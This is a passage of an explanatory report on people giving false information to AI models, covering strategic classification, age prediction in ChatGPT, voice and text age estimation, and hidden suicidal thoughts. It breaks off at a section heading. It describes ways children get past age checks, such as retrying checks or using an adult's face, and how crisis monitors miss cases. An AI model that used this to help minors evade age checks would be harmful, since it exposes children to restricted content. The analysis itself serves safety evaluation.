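Computer scientists call this kind of problem *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" chooses a rule for sorting people and a "Contestant" may then alter the facts about himself to get a better result, which takes money or effort. Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose natural score is at least 50, and everyone is willing to fake up to 10 extra points. The lender can set the pass mark at 60 and approve exactly the right people. But those with natural scores of 50 to 59 then have to fake points to get a loan they deserve, and they are refused if they are honest.

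Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding nearly optimal rules when how hard it is to fake follows a certain simple pattern. Without that pattern, the problem can be too hard to solve efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than its close neighbours.

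### When people knew the rule

In the last stage of the Kenyan experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that they had a certain trait, such as a high income, high intelligence or advanced technical skills. The researchers randomly assigned either the standard or the adjusted rule and randomly chose whether to disclose it. When they disclosed it, participants saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings.

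The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and paid a little for texts received. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It counted evening texts instead of texts received, because evening texts were harder to fake.

The table shows the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits, with large errors counted more heavily.

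| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All traits, standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All traits, adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income, standard rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income, adjusted rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |

When participants knew the rule, the adjusted version had an 11 percent smaller error across all traits (p = 0.021). The differences for income alone and for hidden rules were not statistically significant. Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent, but switching to the adjusted rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 percent. A company that had to explain its algorithm would therefore lose some accuracy, but much less if it switched to the adjusted rule than if it published the rule it already had.

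Keeping the rule secret didn't stop participants from changing their behaviour, but they often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the traits, 61 percent of the estimated changes among participants who didn't know the rule went against what it rewarded. Among those who knew the rule, 75 percent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, though most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

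The advantage of the adjusted rule may be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose traits partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, which favours traits that are sensitive to faking. Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. Even if nobody faked, using it would reduce the typical error by little more than 1 percent compared with paying everyone the same amount, and allowing for faking can only protect the information that phone use already contains.

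### Signals an assistant could use

Typing a false statement to an assistant takes even less effort than sending extra texts. People also misreport when the stakes are less immediate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

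In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight approaches zero as faking becomes easier. An assistant that applied this result would largely ignore a user's claim to be a doctor if that claim unlocked restricted answers, and real doctors would get worse help. It could still believe a user who claims to be vegetarian, because users usually gain nothing by lying about that.

A developer who wanted to replace typed claims would look for signals that are harder to fake, and these are often more intrusive. The Kenyan app tried to record each phone's location every five minutes, along with Wi-Fi connections and an anonymous identifier for the other person in every call. The share of time spent within half a kilometre of the study's office had the highest estimated cost of all the behaviours in the appendix. That estimate is so large that it mainly shows that people hardly responded to the payment,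 and costs in different units are hard to compare. But the number of different people who text someone was much harder to fake than the number of texts, and measuring it requires information about that person's contacts. Measuring how much a habit varies from day to day requires a longer history.

More intrusive signals aren't always more reliable. Average call length was very hard to fake, although it reveals less about a person's life than their location does. Battery level was among the better predictors but easy to change. A developer could therefore compare how intrusive and how reliable signals are before collecting the most intrusive ones, including when estimating a user's age from behaviour.

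The method also needs information that an assistant's developer may not have. In Kenya, participants stated their incomes in a survey before any payment depended on them. If users already hide a trait, the developer has no reliable answers to learn from in the first step. The second step requires paying people to fake their behaviour, or at least varying the rule at random. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 experts and online workers to predict how much people would change each behaviour. The correlation between these predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, using the predictions improved the disclosed rule for income but not the one for intelligence.

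### When some people can fake more cheaply

In the example with texts and calls, the standard rule's estimates were 0.5 too low for people who couldn't fake. Other people's faking caused this error, and the adjusted rule reduced it to 0.17. In Kenya, people who reported advanced technical skills found it 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. But someone at the 90th percentile of all users found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a developer who corrected only for technical skill would miss most of the difference.

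A lender that uses a pass mark can treat the groups even more unequally. Suppose half of its applicants can add 10 points to their scores by faking and the other half only 2. With a pass mark of 60, the lender rejects applicants in the second half with natural scores of 50 to 57, who deserve a loan. If it lowers the mark to 52 to include them, it also approves applicants in the first half with natural scores of 42 to 49. It could set a separate mark for each half, but it would have to collect or infer more about applicants to find out who can fake.

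Accuracy and fairness can also conflict. If the people a lender wants to find are also the best at faking, their faking helps to identify them, so Björkegren and colleagues' method may give more weight to a signal that is easy to fake. Someone with the same income but less skill or free time would then get a lower score. Faking also takes effort, and the 2020 paper points out that a firm may accept a rule that makes everyone waste effort, while a government concerned with people's welfare might not.

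*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to such models. In a hypothetical case, a user who makes a false claim gains 10 points if nobody checks it and loses 50 if someone does. Users who lie lose points on average once the chance of a check exceeds one in six. The developer could therefore ask just over a sixth of users for proof instead of tracking everyone's location. This would collect less data overall but impose heavier penalties, and an honest user without proof could be punished as a liar.

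## Children who register as adults

A child who gives their true birth year when signing up for an online service may be refused an account or given a restricted one, so many give a false year. Assistants now face this problem on a large scale. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a research summary from the UK's communications regulator, reports that eight in 10 children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults.

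### How many children give a false age

In August 2024, 22 percent of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over. Among 8- to 15-year-olds, the figure was 20 percent. Both figures come from Ofcom research cited in Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Ofcom designed the survey to estimate the minimum number of children with a false age, so the true number may be higher.

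Children have two main reasons to overstate their age, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online User Ages Wave 3 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*. Most platforms require users to be at least 13, and some reserve features such as direct messages or adult content for profiles aged at least 16 or 18. Many of the children with adult profiles may never have claimed to be 18. A child who joins at eight by claiming to be 13 will have a profile age of 18 when they are really 13, because the profile keeps the false birth date.

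These figures cover social media, and children may be more or less honest with a chatbot. Newer figures from the same survey are unlikely. Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* says the regulator has cancelled the next edition because the method is no longer feasible now that platforms have to follow new child protection rules and the online landscape is changing.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

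Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a program to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Users who say they are under 18 when they sign up get extra restrictions automatically, so the program matters most for children who claim to be adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the age the user stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. If the estimate is uncertain or information is missing, OpenAI says it applies the safer version of ChatGPT.

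That version is now called ChatGPT for Teens. It limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content promoting extreme dieting. An account can move into it at any time, even after the user has had the adult version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

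Once a user proves they are an adult, OpenAI stops predicting their age. Someone who objects to the analysis of their behaviour can therefore end it, but only if OpenAI offers verification for their account and they show Persona their face or a document.

Accounts that the program classes as under 18 also carry no ads, so an adult who doesn't mind losing the restricted content might not correct the mistake. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it loses advertising money on each adult account that moves into the teen version. Its stated policy of choosing the safer version when unsure goes against that interest, but outsiders can't see how much uncertainty triggers the policy.

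### What a 12 percent error means

In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction program had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* summarise the report. The error mattered especially because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic chats for adults. It postponed that launch in early March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. OpenAI acknowledges that "age prediction is not perfect", but neither its January announcement nor its help page gives an error rate.

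If the program misses 12 percent of minors, its sensitivity is 88 percent. The reports don't include the percentage of adults it wrongly flags, so the table uses an assumed rate of 5 percent. It applies both rates to 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All accounts | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

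The program correctly classifies 95 percent of adults, but adults still make up a third of the flagged accounts because they outnumber minors nine to one. In a service for office workers with only 20 minors among 1,000 users, the same program would flag about 18 minors and 49 adults, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

The example roughly matches ChatGPT's mix of users, scaled down by a million. The Decoder reports about 100 million underage users a week, and ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. With that many users, the program would treat 12 million minors as adults and, if the invented 5 percent were right, restrict about 45 million adults.

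The 88 percent may also overstate how well the program finds children who lie about their age. It is unclear from the reports whether the figure covers all minors or only those who registered as adults. Suppose it covers all minors, and 22 of every 100 registered as adults, the same share as on social media. The other 78 get the teen version because they registered as minors, so the 12 the program misses must all be among the 22. The program then catches only 10 of those 22, or 45 percent.

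### Accounts that never switched

Testers for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, registered with ChatGPT as adults and then behaved like children. They used these accounts repeatedly over many days, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute published in October 2026. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even when a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

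Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), relying on a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI disputed the institute's findings and said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. Test accounts might behave differently from real ones if the testers worked during school hours or wrote in ways that looked adult, or if the program needs a longer history than the tests provided. In the same assessment, alerts to parents about self-harm and similar dangers arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

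A lack of history is a weak defence, however, because OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when information is incomplete, as it seems to be for a new account whose user claims to be 13. Either the program rated these users as very likely to be adults, or the safer default doesn't apply to everyone who has stated an adult age. The tests don't show which explanation is right or measure the error rate for real teenagers, but they show that a child could tell ChatGPT their age and keep the adult version.

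OpenAI could respond to such statements without collecting anything new. A user who claims to be 13 usually has little to gain from lying, so ChatGPT could apply the teen restrictions until the user verified their age. This would wrongly restrict some adults, such as a novelist writing in a child's voice or someone who pretends to be 13 to avoid ads. It would also work less well once children learned about it, because those who wanted the adult version would stop mentioning their age. ChatGPT would then not know a child's age when it needed it, such as when the child asked how much of a medicine to take.

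### Where the true ages come from

To learn to tell minors from adults, a program needs accounts whose users' ages are known. The easiest source is the age that users state when they register, but this mislabels children who registered as adults. If the developer removes doubtful accounts, those children disappear from the training data.

Wrong age labels matter even when there are few of them. In an invented example of 1,000 accounts, 900 belong to adults, 78 to minors who gave their true age and 22 to minors who registered as adults. Those 22 lied mostly to get role play that the teen version blocks, so they use the assistant differently from the minors who told the truth.

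| Main use of the account | Minors who told the truth | Minors registered as adults | Adults | Minors according to stated age | Minors according to true age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework after school | 70 | 6 | 30 | 66% | 72% |
| Role play late at night | 8 | 16 | 10 | 24% | 71% |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 860 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the program flags any kind of use where more than half the accounts belong to minors. With true ages, it would flag both homework and role play, catching all 100 minors along with 40 adults. With stated ages, role play appears to be mostly for adults, so the program flags only homework. The developer, checking against the same stated ages, finds that the program catches 70 of 78 minors, or about 90 percent. It actually catches 76 of 100, including only 6 of the 22 who lied. The other 70 had already given their real age, so the program has identified only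 six minors the developer didn't already know about.

Only 22 of the 922 "adult" labels in this example (2.4 percent) are false, so a developer might reasonably think the data were clean. OpenAI discloses the kinds of signals its program uses and says it is learning from the rollout which ones improve accuracy. It doesn't say in the announcement or on the help page which ages the program learned from, how it checked them, or how accuracy differs between teenagers who tell the truth and those who don't.

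Selfies and documents provide more reliable ages, but mostly for adults wrongly flagged as minors. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 45 wrongly flagged adults verify their age. The developer can then train the program not to repeat those 30 mistakes. But the 12 minors whom the program treats as adults are never asked to verify their age, so the developer learns nothing about them. A program that learned only from these corrections would gradually flag fewer people and might miss more children while appearing to improve. The developer also can't assume that everyone who doesn't verify is a minor, because 15 of the remaining 103 flagged accounts belong to adults who objected to the check, didn't notice it or preferred to have no ads.

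Yahoo dealt with missing song ratings by asking people to rate songs chosen at random. A developer could likewise ask a random sample of users who registered as adults to prove their age. But a child would have good reason to refuse or to use an adult's face to pass the check, and an adult who valued privacy might refuse too.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes a less intrusive check, which compares totals and doesn't identify any child. Ofcom asked four social media services that infer users' ages how many users they were protecting as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. The services' own age labels can't distort those estimates. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, which suggests that they may have failed to detect many children. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates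 included people who weren't logged in, while the services generally counted only accounts.

Ofcom's evidence on dating apps shows why a service's own count of mistakes can mislead. Four dating services later identified under 0.04 percent of the users who had completed an age check as being under 18. But audience data suggest that 12 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds online in the UK visited at least one of the three largest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the new rules. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, and a visit doesn't prove that someone got past the check. Still, those who visited spent an average of one to four hours on an app that month, which suggests that some children got in and the services rarely noticed.

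### Estimating age from writing

A child who never states an age may still mention a school timetable or a parent who takes away the phone at ten o'clock. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can combine such clues to identify minors. They built 8,328 Chinese dialogues, some based on anonymised requests for emotional support and others on school and adult courses. In the 1,665 dialogues reserved for the final test, half the speakers were minors and none stated their age directly.

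The system makes the model follow a fixed procedure in which it must quote the words that support its conclusion and decide whom each clue describes, so that it doesn't mistake a mother who mentions her daughter's exam for a schoolgirl. The model also compares the dialogue with similar past cases. Another model then repeatedly proposes changes to the instructions, and the system keeps a change only if it passes a set of tests.

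| | Minors caught | "Minor" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with a simple prompt | 88% | 83% |
| Full system | 90% | 94% |
| Without the rule on quoting evidence | 86% | 94% |
| Without similar cases and other context | 92% | 87% |

The main benefit was fewer wrongly flagged adults. On a score that combines the two columns, almost two-thirds of the improvement came with the first version of the structured procedure, and the rest from later revisions. Zhang and colleagues separately tested when the system should estimate age, since a mention of school shouldn't be enough to start an investigation. On a different dataset, revising the rule for when to estimate age raised the share of suitable requests that led to an estimate from 72 to 86 percent.

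The system got 94 percent of its verdicts right, while a third of the flags in the earlier example were wrong. Most of this difference comes from the mix of users. The results imply that the system flagged about 6 percent of adults. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults, so 38 percent of its flags would be wrong. It might make fewer mistakes with ordinary adults, because the researchers deliberately chose adults who resembled teenagers.

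A more serious limitation for this purpose is that the dialogues are synthetic, so they can't show how real children write when they are trying to pass as adults. Topics of conversation are among the signals that are easy to fake, since such a child could stop asking for help with homework. When the system has too little evidence, it classes the speaker as an adult, which is the opposite of OpenAI's stated policy. People also find the task hard. Fifty adults judged 40 of the dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 73 percent of the time, but only 55 percent on borderline cases.

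A system that reads chats for signs of school age could also infer an illness or a pregnancy that the user chose not to mention. Zhang and colleagues cite *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab and colleagues, as evidence that language models can recover sensitive facts from indirect clues in text. Withholding a fact therefore offers less protection than users may expect. Zhang and colleagues advise against using an age estimate on its own to trigger serious automatic decisions, and recommend that people be able to appeal.

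### Estimating age from speech

Young children often talk to assistants instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of 278 American children, all under 13, to three general-purpose models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. Depending on the model and the recording, the models answered wrongly between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the time. Two of the models did much worse when given a transcript of the same 30 seconds of speech instead, and each classified more than half of the children as over 13.

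The study included no adults, so a program that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show how many adults the models would mistake for children.

Errors in an age check matter more when users can retry it. In one part of the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "over 13" 6.1 percent of the time. But the researchers asked it about each child 27 times, with different background noise, and it made the mistake at least once for 68 percent of the children. A service that lets users repeat a failed check and accepts the first pass would eventually let most of these children through. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and so does asking the model two questions. When Stewart and colleagues required a model to answer "over 13" and also to estimate an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3 percent in ten of twelve comparisons.

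How a service treats unanswered age checks can matter more than the model's accuracy. With six-second recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview often gave no answer, and 42.5 percent of the answers it did give were wrong. Its error rate would be 14.7 percent if a service treated the unanswered cases as children, and 80.1 percent if it treated them as adults. The model's successor refused to answer for one set of children, so its error rate for them was zero or 100 percent depending on the same choice, and neither figure measures whether it can recognise a child. An error rate for an age check therefore means little unless the developer also explains what happens when the check gives no answer.

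### Comparing ways to check age

Developers can combine several methods, each of which makes different mistakes and requires different information.

| Method | Likely mistakes | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting age from behaviour | Misses children who act like adults and flags some adults | The service analyses everyone's activity, including children's |
| Matching a photo document to a live image | Children use an adult's help or a false document, and adults without a document fail | A document and an image of the face |
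| Estimating age from a face | Wrong by a few years, so most errors fall near the age limit | An image of the face, which can stay on the user's device |
| Age signal from a phone or app store | Children use an adult's device, or someone enters the wrong age when setting it up | One age record that many services rely on |
| Teen version for everyone without proof | Restricts every adult who doesn't verify | Nothing, unless the user wants the adult version |

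Even an accurate program that predicts age from behaviour needs the child to use the service first, so Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules it out as a way to enforce a minimum age. The UK plans to ban under-16s from ten large social media platforms, starting in March 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom considers four checks reliable for this purpose: photo documents, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimates. Ofcom rejects stated ages and parental consent. Platforms may infer some adults' ages from past activity, but many adults will have to prove theirs.

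A service can make facial estimates safer by setting the pass mark above the legal age. Ofcom calls this higher mark a *challenge age*. If estimates can be wrong by up to four years, a pass mark of 18 could let some 14-year-olds through. Raising it to 22 would stop any minor from passing, but some adults as old as 25 would have to show a document. Four of the five social media services in Ofcom's analysis that put harmful content behind an age check used facial estimates without a challenge age.

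Identity documents give a more definite answer, but storing them is riskier. In 2025, a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor held to review age appeals. Because appeals exist to correct errors, the people at risk included adults whom Discord had wrongly restricted. Services can reduce the risk by deleting images quickly or by having an outside company check the documents and report only whether the user passed.

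Children can also get round these stricter checks. In a survey that Ofcom cites, 16 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds knew how to do so, and 5 percent said they had done it in the past year. Ofcom warns that the second figure may be too low because some children won't admit it to a researcher. Some children use an adult's account, or ask a parent or older sibling to complete the check. Better face recognition wouldn't stop a parent from completing the check with their own face.

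A parent could enter a child's age on a device once, and each app would receive only a signal showing whether the user was under 18. This could be less intrusive than proving age separately to every service, and a child couldn't change the signal by typing a different birth year. But the signal would be based on the age entered at setup, regardless of who was using the device, so it would fail on a shared tablet. Ofcom expects app stores, operating systems and devices to play a larger part, and plans to report on app stores by January 2027.

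Giving everyone the teen version until they prove their age protects the most children. In the example of 1,000 accounts, it would cover the 12 minors whom age prediction missed, unless they faked the proof. It would also require 855 more adults to verify their age or accept restrictions, about 71 for each extra child. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is restricted, since restricting erotic role play is easier to justify than restricting help with a spreadsheet.

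A service can leave most features open and require proof of age only for the riskiest ones. When five social media services did this in the UK, between 2 and 5 percent of their active users completed a check each month from July to November 2025, according to Ofcom. Adults who never asked for the restricted content didn't have to prove their age, and children who had registered with a false age still had to pass the check to see it. But the service has to recognise risky content reliably, including in conversations that begin harmlessly. Across all the services UK children use, 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in a four-week period late in 2025, compared with 70 percent before the new rules.

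## Suicidal thoughts that users do not state

People who are thinking about suicide may hide it from an assistant for the same reasons they hide it from a doctor, such as shame, doubt that anything will help, or fear of what the listener will do. Many talk about work or sleep and leave out the suicidal thoughts without ever giving a false answer, so the assistant has no reason to offer help for them. Clinicians have faced this problem for much longer than developers, and their records give some idea of how often people hide these thoughts.

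### What people tell clinicians, friends and family

Clinicians call thoughts of ending one's own life *suicidal ideation*. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom later died by suicide. Each study recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation at an earlier assessment, so the researchers could measure how well expressing it predicted later suicide.

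| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who died by suicide who had expressed ideation (sensitivity) | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Other people who had expressed ideation (false-positive rate) | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| People who had expressed ideation who later died by suicide | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

In non-psychiatric settings, such as primary care and the armed forces, nearly 80 percent of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Some of them probably had no suicidal thoughts to report at the time, because such thoughts can come and go quickly and the studies assessed people at the start of a follow-up period that often lasted years. Sensitivity, the share of people who died by suicide who had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, ranged from 0 to 97 percent in individual studies.

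The bottom row of the table comes from the 29 studies that followed whole groups for an average of nine years. Outside psychiatric settings, only about 3 in 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide. McHugh and colleagues conclude that clinicians should ask about such thoughts because the answer reveals distress, even though it predicts suicide poorly. An assistant can't assume that a user who says nothing is safe, or that one who mentions suicide is about to act.

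Surveys can measure concealment more directly by asking people whom they have told. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) analysed answers from 14,322 adults in the north-west of the Netherlands. Five percent had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past year, and 48 percent of these had told nobody. People who had told nobody tended to have fewer social contacts, but also less frequent suicidal thoughts and better health. Another 298 people declined to answer the question about suicidal thoughts. If all of them had had such thoughts, the rate would have been 7 percent.

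*Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts and found that 76 percent had told someone. This is higher than the Dutch figure, possibly because it covers disclosures over a person's whole life. Rodriguez and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues, which found that under half of people had disclosed their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The share was higher in studies covering a longer period, and higher for disclosures written online than for spoken ones.

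Of the people in the American survey who had told someone, 40 percent had told a partner, 34 percent a friend and 21 percent a parent. About 35 percent had told a mental health professional, and under 6 percent had told a suicide prevention hotline. After accounting for other differences, Black participants had 72 percent lower odds of having told anyone than white participants, and Hispanic participants had 34 percent lower odds. A program that learned to recognise risk only from people who had told someone would therefore have too few examples from these groups.

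People in treatment often keep suicidal thoughts from the professionals treating them. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 191 (39 percent) had not told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason, given by 133 people, was concern that the professional would not keep the thoughts confidential. Some wrote that they feared being sent to hospital, and 61 said that the professional had never asked.

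On average, young people who had not told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts had less severe thoughts than those who had. But 28 percent of those who had not told their clinician had attempted suicide at some point, so a developer could not treat people who stay silent as a low-risk group. The survey recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and 84 percent of them were female, so the figures may not apply to all young patients.

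### Patients who take back an earlier answer

A clinician can sometimes discover a false answer by comparing it with an older one. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, studied a children's hospital in Chicago whose suicide screening asks every patient aged 10 or over whether they have ever attempted suicide. Someone who truthfully answers "yes" can't truthfully answer "no" later, but patients who had reported an attempt answered "no" in 140 of about 500 repeat screenings.

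The researchers checked the medical records of all 140. In 26 cases, the *first* answer was wrong, for example because the patient had misunderstood the question or had planned an attempt without making one. In another 40, staff assessed the patient anyway, often because they knew of a psychiatric history. In the remaining 74, staff did not assess suicide risk any further because of the denial.

In nearly half of those 74 cases, nobody had assessed the patient after the original "yes" either. Ros and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been less willing to mention the attempt again because nothing had happened the first time. Others may have wanted to avoid another psychiatric assessment, since 93 percent of the later visits were for a medical complaint. The records can't show which explanation is right, and some patients may have answered follow-up questions that staff did not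 record.

Ros and colleagues recommend that clinicians be able to look up earlier screening results. This requires no new questions, but it would reintroduce some errors, because the older answer was wrong in 19 percent of the reversals. An assistant with a memory could similarly compare a user's earlier and current statements, but it would also need to check which one was wrong before acting on either.

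### What a count of conversations leaves out

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, compare this with the US national crisis line, which handles several times fewer conversations.

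The estimate leaves out people who never mention suicide to ChatGPT, people who only hint at it, and explicit statements that OpenAI's software fails to recognise. Subtracting the estimate from a survey figure, such as the Dutch 5 percent, wouldn't show how many users are silent, because the survey asked about any serious thoughts of suicide over a year and OpenAI counted signs of planning in a single week.

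Changes in the count are hard to interpret too. It could rise because more users are in danger, because users have become more open, or because the software has improved. If it fell after OpenAI began alerting parents, the alerts might have helped users or led them to stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

Some users write about their distress but present it as something else. Families have sued several chatbot developers over suicides, and Character.AI settled a first group of these lawsuits in January 2026. Some of the families' complaints describe users who presented their distress as fiction. An assistant that believes such a user records that they are writing a story, so its information about the user is false, not just incomplete.

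Most people who ask for help with a sad story really are writing one. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users who ask for help with a story about suicide are describing themselves. If the assistant treats all of them as being in danger, it is wrong about 980 people. If it believes them all, it misses 20. Without having to decide who is telling the truth, the assistant can leave dangerous details out of every answer, help with the characters and their feelings, and ask how the writer is doing.

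### Putting a limit on missed cases

A developer can't count the cases its monitor misses by looking only at those it catches. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find missed cases. The study examined Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, whose staff led the research. Ash can offer crisis information in its replies. A separate program scans users' messages and shows a banner with crisis information when it detects risk.

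Another language model checked 20,000 past conversations four times each for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 800. The banner program had already caught 456 of them, so clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases. Ash had given crisis information in its reply in 77 of these, but the users in the other three, which involved self-injury, had received none.

This check could find only cases that the second model had flagged, so the researchers also gave clinicians 600 randomly chosen conversations without showing them either program's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and Ash had given crisis information in all six.

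Finding no misses in 600 conversations doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of all conversations were misses, the chance of drawing 600 without finding one would be

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.5 percent, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper 95 percent limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, here 3/600, or 0.5 percent.

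The 0.5 percent limit is a share of all conversations, and only 1 percent of the sample contained any sign of risk, so the failure rate among risky conversations could be much higher. By the same reasoning, finding no misses among six risky conversations allows for a true miss rate of up to 39 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take about 60 risky conversations, which means reading roughly 6,000 chosen at random.

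The limit also applies only to users who agreed to share their conversations for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the service. People who fear anyone finding out about their suicidal thoughts seem especially likely to refuse to share their conversations.

Finally, the clinicians could judge only what users had written. If someone with suicidal thoughts mentioned only insomnia, the clinicians would record no risk, and the monitor would be scored as correct if it also found none. Reading more conversations would not fix this, so a developer would need evidence from outside the chats, such as an anonymous survey asking whether users had held back suicidal thoughts. Randomised response could keep each person's answer private, but it would need a large sample for something so uncommon.

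### Indirect signs of risk

Developers could also look for risk in what people do write. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists some of the indirect signs clinicians look for, such as feeling like a burden to others or cut off from them. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-injury, but an assistant usually doesn't know about it.

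In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could find signs of unstated suicidal thoughts on Reddit. They chose 500 people who had posted in a forum for suicidal thoughts and 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum. For the first group, the software used only what they had written before their first post in that forum. Two psychologists reviewed 150 of these users' earlier posts and found nothing explicitly suicidal for 87 percent of them.

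| What the program read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own posts | 84% |
| Posts by ten people closely connected to the user | 83% |
| Both of these | 90% |
| Both, plus the user's comments and other people's replies | 71% |

The program did best when it also used posts by people the user interacted with. Those people were more likely to discuss distress if the user later posted in the suicide forum. Using their posts makes the method more intrusive, because it analyses people who may not know that their posts are helping to assess someone else. However, the most intrusive version, which gave the program all the available data, was the least accurate.

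An accuracy of 90 percent in this test would mean much less in practice, because half of the people in the test were in the at-risk group. If only 10 in 1,000 users are at risk, and the program still catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else, it would flag 9 users who are at risk and 99 who are not. About 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. The real figure could be higher, because the comparison group had avoided mental health forums, so the program never had to distinguish suicidal thoughts from ordinary sadness or depression.

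A bigger problem for finding people who stay silent is that everyone in the first group eventually posted in the suicide forum, on average only a day and a half after their last post elsewhere. The program therefore learned to recognise people who were about to disclose suicidal thoughts. People who never disclose such thoughts may write differently, and the study could not identify them.

An assistant could use its memory of earlier conversations in a similar way, and might learn about past suicide attempts. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and away from it, sometimes within a single conversation. A stored label such as "high risk" could be wrong within hours but might affect the user for much longer.

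### Why people confide in software

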